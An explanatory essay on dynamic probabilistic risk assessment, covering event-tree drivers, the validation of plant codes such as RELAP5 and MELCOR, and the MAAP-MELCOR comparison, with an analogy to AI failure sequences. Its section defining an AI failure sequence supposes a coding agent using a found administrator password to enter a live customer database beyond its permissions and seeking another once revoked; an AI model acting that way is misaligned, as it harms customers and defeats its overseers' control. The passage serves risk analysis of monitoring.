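# Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment without a validated simulator: plant codes and AI systems

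## What does the simulator do in a dynamic event tree?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists the accident sequences that a technical system could go through and estimates how likely and how harmful each one is. Nuclear engineers use it in licensing and in decisions about repair and maintenance. In dynamic PRA, a computer model simulates the plant over time to generate the accident sequences, so the results can be no better than the model. Engineers have tested such models of nuclear plants against experiments. AI systems also fail in sequences, with monitors and people who may or may not step in, but nobody has a model of them with a comparable record of testing.

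*Analysis of PWR Station Blackout Sequence Using MELCOR* (Sandt, Cohn and colleagues, 2018) defines the three levels of nuclear PRA by how far the accident has gone. Level 1 ends with damage to the fuel, Level 2 ends with a breach of the containment (the sealed building around the reactor), and Level 3 tracks the release into the environment.

### The ordinary event tree

The standard tool is the event tree, which engineers have combined with fault trees since about the mid-1960s, according to *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025). The analyst starts from an initiating event, such as the loss of outside power, and lists a series of yes-or-no questions. Did the diesel generators start? Did the crew restore power in time? Each question splits the tree, and each path from the initiating event to the end of the tree is one accident sequence. The analyst uses fault trees to calculate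 the probabilities at the splits by breaking a system's failure down into failures of its parts.

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. If the diesels fail to start with probability 0.01, and the crew then fails to restore power in time with probability 0.1, that path has probability 0.001 given the initiating event. Alfonsi, Rabiti and colleagues (2013), in *RAVEN*, point to two weaknesses of this scheme: it does not model timing explicitly, and the state of the plant does not affect the probability of the next event. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dynamic Event Tree Branching* adds that the analyst fixes the order of events in advance, and that a system that switches on and off several times during an accident is hard to represent in such a tree.

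These gaps matter most where people react to a changing plant. Siu observes in *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants*, an opinion paper for staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that operators took a step that made things worse in all three major nuclear accidents. At Three Mile Island they throttled the high-pressure water supply, at Chernobyl they disabled an automatic shutdown signal, and at Fukushima they isolated a passive cooling condenser. In each case, they acted partly because of what the plant was doing at the time.

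Siu also warns against caricaturing conventional PRA, which does account for time, but indirectly. Engineers run plant simulations beforehand and use the results to set success criteria (how much cooling is enough, and for how long) and time windows for recovery. In a dynamic event tree, the simulator runs inside the tree and determines when branches occur and how each one ends.

### Driver and simulator

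A dynamic event tree needs two programs. The simulator computes how the system evolves under a given set of conditions. The driver starts the simulator runs, splits them at branch points and keeps the probabilities. ADAPT and RAVEN are drivers. The simulators they run are usually plant codes, such as RELAP, which computes coolant flow and heat, or MELCOR, which covers core melt and the release of radioactive material. With small differences between drivers, the work goes like this:

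1. The driver starts the simulator at the initiating event, with an input file that describes the plant.
2. The simulator runs until the plant meets a branching condition. In RAVEN this can be a set time, a demand on a component (a relief valve has to open), or a threshold, such as the pressure at which a pipe has a 10% chance of having burst.
3. The simulator stops and writes a restart file, which holds the physical state of the plant at that moment.
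4. The driver creates one new branch for each possible outcome, changes the input accordingly, and multiplies the parent's probability by the conditional probability of that outcome.
5. Each new branch continues from the parent's restart file until it meets a condition of its own.
6. A branch ends when it reaches the maximum simulated time or an exit condition such as overheated fuel cladding, or when the simulator crashes. Some drivers also prune, which means that they abandon any branch whose probability falls below a limit.
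7. A rule set by the analyst classifies each end state, for instance as core damage or no core damage.

Pruning branches whose probability falls below a limit may distort the result. Ten thousand abandoned branches with a probability of one in a million each add up to 1%, which can be far larger than the damage probability the analyst is trying to estimate. Alfonsi and colleagues therefore gave RAVEN's users no direct way to set such a limit. Analysts also have to decide how to count runs that crash. Siu mentions developers who count a stalled run as a system failure, and advises reviewers to check how much of the result comes from that convention.

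Alfonsi and colleagues also write the division of labour as mathematics. They split the state of the plant into x, the quantities that the plant code solves for (pressures, temperatures, flows), and v, the quantities under the control system (valve positions, pump settings):

dx/dt = F(x, v, t)

dv/dt = V(x, v, t)

RAVEN holds v constant for a short time step while RELAP-7, a newer member of the RELAP family, advances x. RAVEN then reads a few monitored quantities and updates v. A stuck valve, for example, changes the pressure, which changes which component has to act next. Trusting a plant code means trusting F, its model of the physics.

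A dynamic event tree loses much of its purpose without that two-way exchange, as an experiment by Sandt and colleagues shows. They had planned to couple MELCOR to a model of operators following emergency guidelines, but software incompatibilities left them with a single MELCOR run that supplied data to the operator model every ten simulated minutes. In one sequence, the simulated operators requested the hydrogen igniters, withdrew the request when the hydrogen concentration became dangerous, and requested them again later. None of this affected the simulated plant, so all ten sequences had the same plant history.

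Once the tree is complete, the damage probability is a sum:

P(damage, given the initiating event) = Σ pᵢ · dᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of sequence i, the product of the conditional probabilities at its splits, and dᵢ is 1 if the simulated end state counts as damage and 0 if it does not. Multiplying the sum by the yearly frequency of the initiating event gives a yearly damage frequency. The driver supplies the weights pᵢ, and the simulator determines which of them the sum includes. A poor estimate of a pump's failure rate shifts some of the pᵢ a little, but an error in the simulator can change a dᵢ from 0 to 1 and add that sequence's entire probability to the sum. The simulator also affects the weights, because the simulated plant state determines which branching conditions arise and therefore which splits exist.

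### A station blackout

In a station blackout, the plant loses both outside power and its own diesel generators. Cooling stops, the core heats up, and the outcome depends on whether power returns in time. Siu gives the usual formula, in which the probability of failing to recover is the probability that the time required, T_R, exceeds the time available, T_A. Statistics on past outages can supply the distribution of T_R, and the plant code supplies T_A.

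As an invented but plausible example, suppose the time to recover power follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 3 hours. The chance that power is still out after t hours is then e^(−t/3). If the code predicts core damage at 6 hours, the chance that power returns too late is e^(−2), or 0.135. If it predicts core damage at 5 hours, the chance is 0.189, which is 40% higher, even though nothing about the grid or the repair crews has changed. With this distribution, predicting core damage an hour earlier always raises the probability by 40%, so moving from 12 hours to 11 has the same relative effect on a much smaller probability.

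A real tree divides the distribution into slices. Suppose the driver cuts the recovery time into ten slices of probability 0.1 and runs one branch for each, with power returning at the median of the slice. Power returns after 4.2 hours in the eighth branch, 5.7 in the ninth and 9.0 in the tenth. If damage comes at 6 hours, only the tenth branch ends in damage and the sum is 0.1. If it comes at 5 hours, the ninth branch also ends in damage and the sum is 0.2. The weights are identical in both trees. Finer slices would bring the sums back to 0.135 and 0.189, but they would not show whether 5 or 6 hours is right.

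The case for a full dynamic tree is stronger when T_A varies. Siu notes that a crew can extend the time available, for example by disconnecting non-essential equipment from the batteries. Early actions then change the deadline for later ones, so a single value of T_A no longer describes the accident. A dynamic tree handles this by giving each branch its own deadline.

Alfonsi and colleagues used RAVEN and RELAP-7 to simulate a blackout with uncertain repair times for the generators and power lines and an uncertain failure temperature for the fuel cladding. The simulation produced 593 branches and 290 complete histories. RELAP-7 could not yet handle long simulations efficiently, so they compressed the accident to make enough failures occur within 2,500 seconds. They also ran it without its capability for two-phase flow, in which steam and water flow together. The study therefore tests RAVEN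 as the driver but does not estimate any real plant's risk.

### A leak outside containment

*A Dynamic Assessment of an Interfacing System Loss of Coolant Accident*, by Jankovsky, Denman and Aldemir, describes a fuller case, in which ADAPT drives MELCOR. In its hypothetical plant, two valves in series separate the reactor's cooling circuit, at 15.5 megapascals, from a shutdown cooling system with a maximum operating pressure of 2 megapascals. A cyberattack on the digital controllers opens both valves while the reactor is at full power and holds them open. If the low-pressure piping or its heat exchanger breaks, reactor water escapes past the containment into an auxiliary building, which staff have to enter to close a valve by hand.

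The tree branches on the strength of the pipe and of the heat exchanger, on whether the operators decide six minutes in to open relief valves, and on how long the manual work takes. It also branches on the state of two room doors, each of which is open with probability 0.1. A closed door bursts when the water behind it reaches either 4 or 6 feet, with equal probability. One inch of water on the floor is enough to delay the staff. The run produced 31,000 branches and 26,000 distinct sequences, took 450 processor-days, and gave a conditional core damage probability of 2.9 in a million.

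The results for different pump-room doors show what the simulator adds. Jankovsky and colleagues used hydrogen as a stand-in for fuel damage, because it forms when uncovered fuel cladding reacts with steam. Expected hydrogen was 1.9 times the average for the whole tree with the door open, 55 times the average with a door that bursts at 4 feet of water, and less than a thousandth of the average with a door that bursts at 6 feet. The 4-foot door holds long enough for the room to flood, then bursts and floods the whole level. An open door spreads the water early but also lets more drains carry it off, and the 6-foot door never burst in any sequence. An analyst drawing a tree by hand, with only "door holds" and "door fails" as options, could easily have missed that the worst case is a door that holds at first and then bursts.

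Other results warrant more caution. Isolating a ruptured heat exchanger after 1,050 seconds led to 2.6 × 10²¹ times as much hydrogen as never isolating it. With a ratio that large, the comparison group must have produced almost none. The paper leaves the cause to further study, yet its conclusion suggests that the pattern could help determine when crews should give up on a repair. The pattern may be real physics, or it may equally be an artefact of the plant model or of testing only a few values for each uncertain quantity. The tree alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

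### Verification, validation and two kinds of uncertainty

Verification means checking that a program computes what its developers intended. Validation means checking its predictions against measurements of the real system, for a stated use. A plant code would pass verification but fail validation if it solved its equations correctly but predicted core damage at 6 hours when a real core would last 5. The stated use matters because a code may predict a pipe leak well and a molten core badly. Siu describes reviews of plant codes as judgements about whether a code is acceptable for a specified application, and writes that dynamic PRA tools as a whole have not gone through validation in the traditional sense.

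Uncertainty also comes in two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance events, such as when a pump fails or power returns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, including doubt about the model, and better evidence can reduce it. A lecture in the NRC's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties* series divides epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analyst left out. Siu recalls a worker who stepped on a gas line to reach something higher up and broke it, causing an explosion and a fire. A simulator can follow that sequence only if someone has included the gas line.

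Drivers can handle some of this. *Hybrid Dynamic Event Tree Sampling Strategy in RAVEN Code*, by Alfonsi, Rabiti and colleagues, is another blackout study with shortened times. RAVEN first draws values for the poorly known inputs and then grows a separate tree for each combination, so chance events branch within a tree and the poorly known inputs vary between trees. Four values each for pipe friction, decay heat (the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown) and reactor power made 64 trees, with an overall failure probability of 9.33 in ten thousand. All 64 used the same RELAP-7 equations, so the differences between them reflect uncertainty about the three inputs but not about F. Error in the structure of the simulator is called model-form error, and more runs do not reduce it.

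### What an AI failure sequence is

An AI failure sequence is a chain of events that starts with a trigger in or around an AI system, can branch along the way, and ends in harm or no harm. Suppose a company gives a coding agent (an AI model that carries out tasks with software tools) permission to change a test database. While fixing a bug, the agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file. The initiating event is the agent's use of that password to open the live customer database, which exceeds its permissions. A monitor, here a second program that reads the agent's commands, may or may not raise an alert. If it does, an on-call engineer has to read the alert, understand it and revoke the password before the agent overwrites customer records.

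This case has the same form as the blackout. The time required is the monitor's delay plus the engineer's, and the company could estimate both from logs and drills. The time available depends on whether the agent goes straight to the records or runs other tests first, whether an error message stops it, and whether it looks for a second password once the first no longer works. A driver could already assign probabilities to the alert and the engineer's response, but it would still need a simulator to compute what the agent does in the meantime.

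## How does a plant code such as RELAP come to be trusted?

Engineers trust RELAP5 to simulate reactor accidents because they have spent decades comparing it with experiments, first on single phenomena and then on scaled-down plants. They trust it only for particular accidents in particular kinds of plant, and in a fair number of the comparisons its predictions did not match the experimental results.

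### Conservation laws and closures

RELAP5 divides the plant into control volumes joined by junctions and computes the pressure, temperature and flow in each volume at each time step. Choi (2019), in *Assessment of verification and validation status*, traces the RELAP family back to a 1960s code that had three such volumes and treated water and steam as a single mixture. RELAP5, which dates from 1979, treats them as two fluids that can have different speeds and temperatures. It solves six equations, for the mass, momentum and energy of each fluid.

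In one dimension, the equation for the mass of steam is:

∂(αρ)/∂t + (1/A) ∂(αρvA)/∂x = Γ

Here α is the share of the volume that steam occupies, ρ and v are the density and velocity of the steam, A is the flow area, and Γ is the rate at which water turns into steam in each unit of volume. The equation means that, in any stretch of pipe, the steam that builds up plus the net amount that flows out must equal the amount that boiling produces. But it gives no value for Γ, which depends on how fast heat passes between water and steam. That rate is different for a few bubbles in water than for a few droplets in steam. Engineers have to supply Γ through a closure relation, typically a formula fitted to measurements.

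Most of the doubt about a plant code concerns its closures. According to NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), the guidance for staff who review such codes, the conservation equations hold wherever their assumptions do, while closures often hold over a much narrower range. For example, Newton's law of cooling treats the heat flow from a surface as proportional to the temperature difference between the surface and the fluid. This leaves out radiation, so a code that relies on the law will give wrong results once radiation becomes significant, even though energy is still conserved.

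### Ranking the phenomena

Since 1974, US rules have required plant owners to show that the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel, would stay below 2,200°F (1,204°C) if the reactor lost its coolant. At first, owners had to use deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as decay heat 20% above the standard value. Boyack, Duffey and colleagues (1988), in *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins Part 1*, cite an early study in which removing a selection of these assumptions lowered one calculated peak by about 700°F. In 1988, the NRC gave owners the alternative of a realistic calculation, provided that they quantified its uncertainty. The NRC and its contractors developed the Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU) method to show how to do that. It has 14 steps:

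1. Specify the accident.
2. Choose the plant.
3. Identify the physical processes involved and rank them by their effect on the safety limit.
4. Freeze one version of the code.
5. Assemble its documentation, including the source and range of each closure.
6. Compare what the accident requires with what the code can model.
7. Choose the separate-effects and integral tests for the comparison.
8. Decide how to divide the plant into volumes, and divide the test facilities the same way.
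9. Measure the code's accuracy against the tests.
10. Find out how its errors change with the size of the facility.
11. Estimate the effect of not knowing the reactor's exact state when the accident starts.
12. Vary each source of uncertainty in calculations for the full plant.
13. Combine the results and add separate allowances for errors that those calculations leave out.
14. State the total uncertainty.

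Boyack and colleagues demonstrated the method on a large break in a cold leg of a Westinghouse plant with four cooling loops. A cold leg is a pipe that carries cooled water back to the reactor vessel. They used TRAC-PF1/MOD1, another plant code for coolant and heat, so their numerical result applies to TRAC, not RELAP5.

Step 3 ranks the processes in an accident because quantifying the uncertainty of every one is impractical. Experts ranked six near the top: flow out of the break, heat stored in the fuel, pump behaviour when steam and water flow through together, gases that do not condense, steam binding and emergency coolant bypass. In steam binding, steam pressure above the core holds back the water that is refilling it. In bypass, emergency water flows round the vessel and out of the break without reaching the core.

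These choices determine which tests matter and which uncertainties are included in the final figure. If the experts overlook a process, the later steps may never reveal it. The NRC warns its reviewers that early rankings can be subjective and advises repeating them as new experimental and calculated results become available.

### Separate-effects tests

A separate-effects test isolates one or a few phenomena so that engineers can check individual closures. Choi lists 23 such cases in the validation suite for RELAP5-3D, Idaho National Laboratory's current version of the code, along with 18 simpler "phenomenological" cases and nine integral ones. The developers rate each comparison as excellent, reasonable, minimal or insufficient, and count the first two ratings as acceptable. Many of the phenomenological cases compare the code with an exact mathematical solution, for example for water falling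 through a vertical pipe, so they test whether the code solves its equations correctly more than whether those equations describe the physics.

In one separate-effects test at the Marviken facility in Sweden, engineers measured how fast water escapes through a break. RELAP5-3D's flow predictions matched the data very well while the water was below its boiling point, but were too low once the water reached it. The developers rated the predictions reasonable overall.

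The tests of reflooding, in which water rises through a hot, uncovered bundle of rods, show that a code can be rated acceptable despite important errors. With slow flooding, RELAP5-3D matched the temperatures in the lower half of the bundle but underpredicted the later cooling of the upper half. With fast flooding, it predicted that the upper rods would cool earlier than they did. Both comparisons were rated "reasonable", although Choi says the slow case shows a weakness in the reflood model that needs attention. Because the error changes direction with the flooding rate, no single correction factor would remove it.

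### Integral tests

Closures that work separately may still fail together, because the output of one becomes the input of the next. Integral tests check the combination in scaled-down plants. LOFT was a small working reactor in Idaho, built for accident experiments, while Semiscale used electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. The suite also includes tests from LOBI and ROSA-IV, two other electrically heated facilities. Choi's results for the main cases include the following:

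| Test | Event | Good agreement | Poor agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOFT L2-5 | Large break | Water level in the emergency tank | Coolant density in the main pipes |
| LOFT L3-7 | 1-inch break | High-pressure emergency injection | Break flow after about 600 seconds |
| LOBI A1-04R | Large break, first phase | System pressure | Upper-core temperatures late in the test |
| ROSA-IV SB-CL-18 | 6-inch break | Pressures in both coolant circuits | Clearing of a water-filled pipe bend |
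| Semiscale, four tests | Natural circulation | Flow of water without steam | Two-phase flow at low power |

For the large break in LOFT, RELAP5-3D predicted a peak cladding temperature 72 to 88°C below the measured one. It also predicted that the peak would come at 13 seconds, but in the experiment it came at 28 seconds. Choi attributes the low temperature to comparing a measurement from a hot rod with a calculation for the average rod of an assembly. That is a plausible explanation for the temperature, but it is less clear that it explains the 15-second difference in timing.

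The ROSA-IV result matters more for event trees, because the code predicted the wrong outcome for a yes-or-no event. The pipe between a steam generator and its pump has a low bend, the loop seal, where water can collect and block the steam. In the experiment, steam pushed the water out of the seal in the intact loop, but in the calculation the water stayed there. This left the simulated core uncovered for longer than the real one, so the error was on the pessimistic side.

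None of the nine integral cases is a station blackout. The Semiscale tests come closest because they involve natural circulation (flow driven by density differences, without pumps), which carries heat out of the core once the pumps lose power. RELAP5-3D predicted the flow well as long as the steam generators held enough water. When the water covered less than about half of the heat-transfer area, the code predicted much more flow than the engineers measured. In a blackout without a working water supply, the steam generators gradually boil dry, so an analyst would want further evidence of the code's accuracy at that stage.

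### From the facility to the plant

To apply results from a small facility to a full-size plant, engineers try to match the dimensionless numbers that express the balance of forces in the two flows. They cannot simply multiply the results by the ratio of the sizes. One such number is the Reynolds number, ρvD/μ, which compares inertia with viscosity. Here ρ is the fluid's density, v its velocity, μ its viscosity, and D the pipe diameter.

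Suppose engineers build a pipe at a fifth of the plant's diameter and fill it with water at the same temperature and pressure. To keep the Reynolds number the same, they have to pump the water five times as fast. But the Froude number, v²/(gD), is then 125 times too high. This number compares inertia with gravity (g) and helps determine whether water settles beneath steam in a horizontal pipe. The NRC accepts that matching everything at once is difficult, if not impossible, for most applications. It therefore requires applicants to identify the numbers that matter most for the accident and to include the remaining distortions in the uncertainty.

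In the CSAU demonstration, Brookhaven National Laboratory compared TRAC with tests of emergency coolant bypass at 1/15, 2/15, 1/5 and full scale. TRAC overpredicted how much emergency water would reach the bottom of the vessel in the small facilities and underpredicted it at full scale, so a correction based on the small tests alone would have made the full-scale prediction worse.

Engineers can state how accurately a code predicts cladding temperature in an integral test facility such as LOFT, but that accuracy does not carry over directly to a plant. Boyack and colleagues therefore gave LOFT, Semiscale and similar facilities only a supporting role. They used the integral tests to increase confidence that the code included the dominant phenomena, and to check the size and direction of the uncertainty calculated for the plant.

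### Blind predictions

A code can also agree well with an old experiment because a user tuned it, rerunning the same case with different settings until the result fit. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants validation to exclude any experiment used for tuning. ONR's *Validation of computer codes and calculation methods* (2024) also warns inspectors about "comfortable" experiments, which a plant owner may have chosen because the code does well on them.

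A stricter check is to calculate an experiment's result without knowing it. In what ONR calls a pre-test calculation, the user has to assume the starting conditions. In a blind calculation, the user usually receives the actual test conditions. In a double-blind calculation, the user has never modelled that facility before. This also tests the user, who chooses how to divide the plant into volumes and which options to switch on. The suite for RELAP5-3D is weaker evidence in this respect, because the developers rerun each new version on experiments whose results they already know.

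A blind prediction can still be right by luck, because two errors can cancel out. The NRC therefore requires comparisons with all the important measured variables. It cites a case in which a code predicted peak cladding temperatures well during reflooding even though it got the amount of steam in the core wrong.

### The uncertainty in peak cladding temperature

To combine these errors, Boyack and colleagues used 184 peak temperatures from TRAC calculations in which they varied inputs such as the fuel's conductivity and the flow through the break. They fitted a simpler formula, called a response surface, to the results and sampled it 50,000 times. For each input they assumed all values within its range were equally likely, because the published data did not support any particular distribution.

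The cladding temperature peaks three times in this accident, once while the coolant escapes and twice during reflooding. Sampling put the 95th percentile of the first peak at 1,447°F, higher than for the other two. Boyack and colleagues then added allowances for five effects that the sampling had left out, and the last peak became the highest:

| Second reflood peak | °F |
|---|---|
| 95th percentile from sampling | 1,336 |
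| Faulty use of a heat-transfer formula in the code | +160 |
| Steam binding at full scale | +106 |
| Dissolved nitrogen | +18 |
| Local effects in the hottest channel | −14 |
| Emergency coolant bypass at full scale | −34 |
| Total | 1,572 |

The total of 1,572°F (856°C) is 628°F below the regulatory limit. The two largest allowances are for known defects in TRAC. Both defects are model-form errors that more sampling would not have revealed.

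The 95% depends on the experts' ranking, the assumed input ranges and the allowances. It is not an observed frequency, because there is no record of repeated cold-leg breaks in full-size plants from which to calculate one. Still, the conclusion that the plant stays below the limit does not require great precision in any of these. The allowances for the last peak add up to 236°F, and they could more than triple before the total reached the 2,200°F limit.

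### Fitness for PRA

A PRA cannot always rely on such a margin, because in a blackout an error of an hour in the predicted time of core damage changes the result, even if the error is on the safe side. Pessimistic assumptions are acceptable in a licensing calculation, but in a PRA they overstate the risk of some sequences and can distort the comparison between sequences.

Choi's description of RELAP5-3D as "fully validated through worldwide use and licensing" is too generous. Wide use brings errors to light but is no substitute for measurements, and Choi's own appendix records several comparisons with only minimal agreement. Choi rates the code on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, giving it 9 for proven technology, 7 for its verification and validation record, and 4 for PRA. The Department of Energy programme behind the assessment was aiming for at least 7 before it passed tools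 on to industry. The PRA score is low because RELAP5-3D has no PRA functions of its own and its coupling to drivers such as RAVEN was still under development. The score does not measure how accurate the physics would be in the sequences a driver generates.

Different users can get different answers from the same established code. Dennis, Campbell and Helton (2018), in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models*, report that some plants that should behave alike in an accident have different success criteria in their PRAs, such as the number of relief valves that must open before low-pressure pumps can cool the core. They attribute such differences to modelling assumptions, how the scenario is defined, accepted variability between calculations and the user's influence. They planned to vary these choices in MELCOR to see how much the results would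 differ.

### Acceptance for a stated use

Regulators assess a plant code for specific uses and do not declare it valid in general. The NRC requires applicants to name the accidents and plant configurations for which they will use the code, and to run all assessments with the frozen version they submit, because even small changes to the code can have unexpected effects. General-purpose codes such as RELAP5 may go through a generic review first, which saves work later, but applicants still have to show that the models and tests cover their particular plant and accident.

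The evidence needed to trust a plant code depends on the accident, because different accidents involve different physics. When a coolant pump stops, the result may depend only on friction, heat transfer to liquid water and the pump's inertia, and full-size plants may already have supplied enough data. A large break in a coolant pipe involves boiling, escaping steam and the refilling of a hot core, so it needs far more tests. The accuracy required also varies, because the NRC compares the uncertainty with the margin available in each case.

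ONR defines validation in terms of a method's intended application. It expects plant owners to state the limits within which the method applies and to keep validating it against new experiments and plant data. ONR has since reissued its guide as *Assurance of validity of data and models*.

This is a problem for dynamic event trees, because a driver can produce sequences that no reviewer had in mind. A branch that starts as an accepted small-break calculation may, after two valve failures and a late repair, reach pressures or flow patterns outside the range in which a closure was tested. RELAP5 may well keep computing as before. The analyst would have to check whether each branch stays within the tested range, and with thousands of branches that check would have to be automatic.

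### Why reactors allow such a programme

The laws that govern water and steam do not change, so a 1970s measurement of flow through a break is still good evidence for a code released in 2018. Water also behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Operators may behave differently over time or when tested, and the six equations do not model their decisions.

Engineers can also examine the parts of an accident separately. They can study flow through a break without a core, or reflood a bundle of heated rods outside a reactor, and then use integral tests to find what the separate experiments missed. This would be much harder if each part behaved completely differently outside the plant.

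Finally, plants change slowly enough for the evidence to remain useful. A test programme can take many years and its results will still apply to most operating reactors, whereas AI developers may replace a model within months. When reactor designs change, the evidence has gaps again. Choi notes that RELAP5-3D does not fully support the new coatings for fuel cladding, or reactors cooled by liquid metal or molten salt.

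## How far does the validation of severe accident codes such as MELCOR reach?

Much less evidence supports plant codes once the core starts to melt. RELAP5 has been tested mostly on coolant flowing past fuel rods that are still standing. Sandia's MELCOR and the Modular Accident Analysis Program (MAAP) from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) also have to simulate what happens after the rods collapse. When engineers ran both codes on the same accident, the results agreed well until the core lost its shape and then diverged. Models of the operating crew, which a dynamic PRA also needs, have been tested even less.

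### Why core melt is hard to test

As long as the fuel rods are standing, engineers know the shape of the channels between them and can copy a section of the core in a test facility. That shape changes as the core melts. Control blades and steel parts melt first, run down and freeze on cooler surfaces below, and fuel rods collapse into rubble. Above about 1,200 K, the zirconium alloy of the cladding reacts with steam, which produces hydrogen and releases heat, for a while at as much as ten times the rate of decay heat. The amount of hydrogen depends on how much hot metal the steam can reach, and therefore on the shape of the debris.

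Most of the experiments are small. EPRI's *Modular Accident Analysis Program (MAAP)* (2014), a joint study with Sandia, cites the VERCORS and Phébus tests, which give insight into melting at the scale of single fuel assemblies. The reactor at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 held 400 assemblies. In the journal paper on the same work, Luxat, Kalanich and colleagues (2016) write that such tests do not fully represent what happens when many processes interact in a whole reactor. MAAP and MELCOR therefore extrapolate from these tests, and their developers had only one full-scale event to check the results against, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2.

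In that accident, molten material collected in a pool above the core plate, which supports the fuel, and later spilled out sideways. Water had returned by then, because the crew briefly restarted a coolant pump after 174 minutes and began high-pressure injection about 20 minutes later. The water cooled the crust around the pool and helped hold the melt in place. Without water, the debris might keep moving downwards instead, and EPRI knew of no reactor-scale data that could show whether it does. CSAU requires engineers to judge how a code's errors change with size. For this they had only tests on small pieces of a core and one real reactor, whose accident was of a different kind from the blackouts that analysts often want to simulate.

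### The MAAP-MELCOR crosswalk

The disagreement emerged when the US Department of Energy tried to work out where the melted fuel in Fukushima's Unit 1 had gone. In the MAAP simulation, practically the whole core poured out of the reactor vessel in about 5 seconds, molten and 100 to 200 K above its melting point. In the MELCOR simulation, the pour took 67 minutes and 56% of the material was solid. The difference matters for safety because a fast, hot pour could melt the containment's steel liner.

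EPRI and Sandia then compared the codes in a study called the crosswalk. *MAAP-MELCOR “Crosswalk” Phase 1 Review and Progress Update* (Kalinich and Luxat, 2014) reports that an early comparison in 2013 was hard to interpret because the two plant models had different water inventories, cooling periods and valve failures. For the next round, the teams matched these inputs as closely as they could.

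The scenario was a simplified version of the Unit 1 accident. The reactor, with a thermal power of 1,380 megawatts, shuts down and loses its normal water supply after 60 seconds. A passive cooling condenser runs for four short periods in the first 48 minutes. After that nothing cools the core, and nobody injects water. A relief valve sticks open at 7 hours because the teams specified that it should. They also disabled a failure of the main steam line that MELCOR might otherwise have produced, so that both codes would follow the same sequence. EPRI reports these results:

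| | MAAP | MELCOR |
|---|---|---|
| Water falls to the top of the fuel | 3.2 h | 2.7 h |
| Hydrogen production begins | 3.7 h | 3.6 h |
| Fuel collapses at the centre of the core | 4.3 h | 5.0 h |
| Fuel collapses at the edge of the core | 5.9 h | not within 15 h |
| Core plate fails | 8.8 h | 5.1 h |
| Bottom of the vessel fails | 12.6 h | 14.45 h |
| Smallest flow area left open in the core | under 10% | over 60% |
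| Heat from oxidation inside the vessel | 35 GJ | 100 GJ |
| Hottest debris at the bottom of the vessel | about 2,700 K | about 2,100 K |

The half-hour difference in the first row comes from the water inventory. The MELCOR model started with about 7,000 kg less water in the core region than in the design data, and the teams removed about 4,000 kg from the MAAP model to bring the two closer. The good agreement at the start is therefore partly due to the set-up, and both simulated cores probably ran dry somewhat early.

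The later divergence has a different cause. In MAAP, molten material fills the gaps in the debris until it blocks the channel completely. Steam can no longer reach much of the hot metal, so hydrogen production falls. The heat stays in the debris, which melts and spreads outwards to the neighbouring fuel. MELCOR treats the debris as spheres of a fixed size, 1 cm across in the core, and always leaves a minimum share of the volume open (the minimum porosity, 5% by default). Steam keeps flowing through, reacts with more metal and carries heat away, so the debris stays cooler and mostly solid.

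Each treatment has a physical argument behind it. MELCOR's is meant to reflect that a core degrades unevenly, so some channels are likely to stay open. MAAP's resembles the blocked core at Three Mile Island. The two codes' developers also used different evidence for the temperature at which fuel collapses. MAAP's value came from matching the Three Mile Island accident, and MELCOR's came from VERCORS. An analyst who used only one code and varied its inputs could easily miss the possibility modeled by the other.

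EPRI puts the difference in hydrogen at about 400 kg. The ratio is less clear. EPRI's summary table gives MELCOR nearly four times as much hydrogen as MAAP, but the text gives MELCOR a total of more than 800 kg. With a difference of 400 kg, that total implies a ratio of at most about two, which is also the usual ratio between the codes. The extra hydrogen raised the containment pressure by roughly 100 kPa in the MELCOR simulation. By 15 hours, however, both codes gave a pressure of about 400 kPa, because the vessel in the MAAP simulation had failed earlier and its debris had produced more hydrogen outside the vessel. A comparison of only the final pressures would therefore have missed the disagreement between the codes.

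The two codes also gave different temperatures for the gas at the top of the vessel. It stayed at or below about 1,000 K in MAAP, while EPRI gives MELCOR's peak as about 1,100 K in one passage and over 1,200 K in another. At full pressure, the higher temperature is enough to make a steel steam line stretch and burst. The reactor would then lose pressure early, and radioactive material could enter the containment without first passing through the pool of water that normally traps some of it. Earlier MELCOR studies of the Peach Bottom plant had found this failure plausible, but MAAP simulations of similar reactors had never produced it. Metal samples from Three Mile Island point to temperatures of about 980°C just above the core and 430°C near the top of the vessel. EPRI considers this consistent with MAAP, although water had returned to that core and the reactor was a different type.

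The crosswalk measures how much the two codes' results differ, which does not establish the error of either code because both could be wrong about the same thing.

### What the divergence means for PRA

Luxat and colleagues argue that these differences do not necessarily affect the main results of a PRA and matter more for judging accident management, such as whether injecting water late helps. This is convincing for Level 1 PRA, which ends at core damage. PRAs often identify core damage by a peak core temperature of about 1,255 K, and the codes differed by only six minutes in when hydrogen production began, at about that temperature. In the invented blackout example, where the mean time to recover power is 3 hours, a six-minute shift changes the damage probability by about 3%.

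EPRI extends the finding to the slow accidents that contribute most to risk in PRAs, because in all of them decay heat gradually boils the water away. This physical argument is reasonable, but the crosswalk tested only one scenario.

The argument is weaker for Level 2, which extends to the containment. In the same example, the chance that power is still out when the vessel fails is 1.5% with MAAP's timing and 0.8% with MELCOR's. This comparison assumes that restoring power just before the vessel would fail is enough to save it, and the codes may well differ on that too.

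In a dynamic event tree, the choice of code would also affect which branches exist. A driver coupled to MELCOR could create a branch in which the steam line bursts, but one coupled to MAAP would not, because the steam line would never get hot enough. EPRI and Sandia suppressed this failure to keep their comparison simple, but an analyst building a dynamic tree would want to include it. The tree would also cover late operator actions, for which the differences between the codes matter more. The reply by Luxat and colleagues is therefore a better defense of a conventional Level 1 PRA than of a dynamic PRA of core melt.

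How much a code error matters also depends on the size of the effect being studied. In the ADAPT-MELCOR study of a leak outside containment, the hydrogen for the two kinds of closed door differed by a factor of more than 50,000, so a twofold error would not reverse their ranking. The result for the open door was only 1.9 times the average, so an error of that size could matter a great deal if it varied between sequences.

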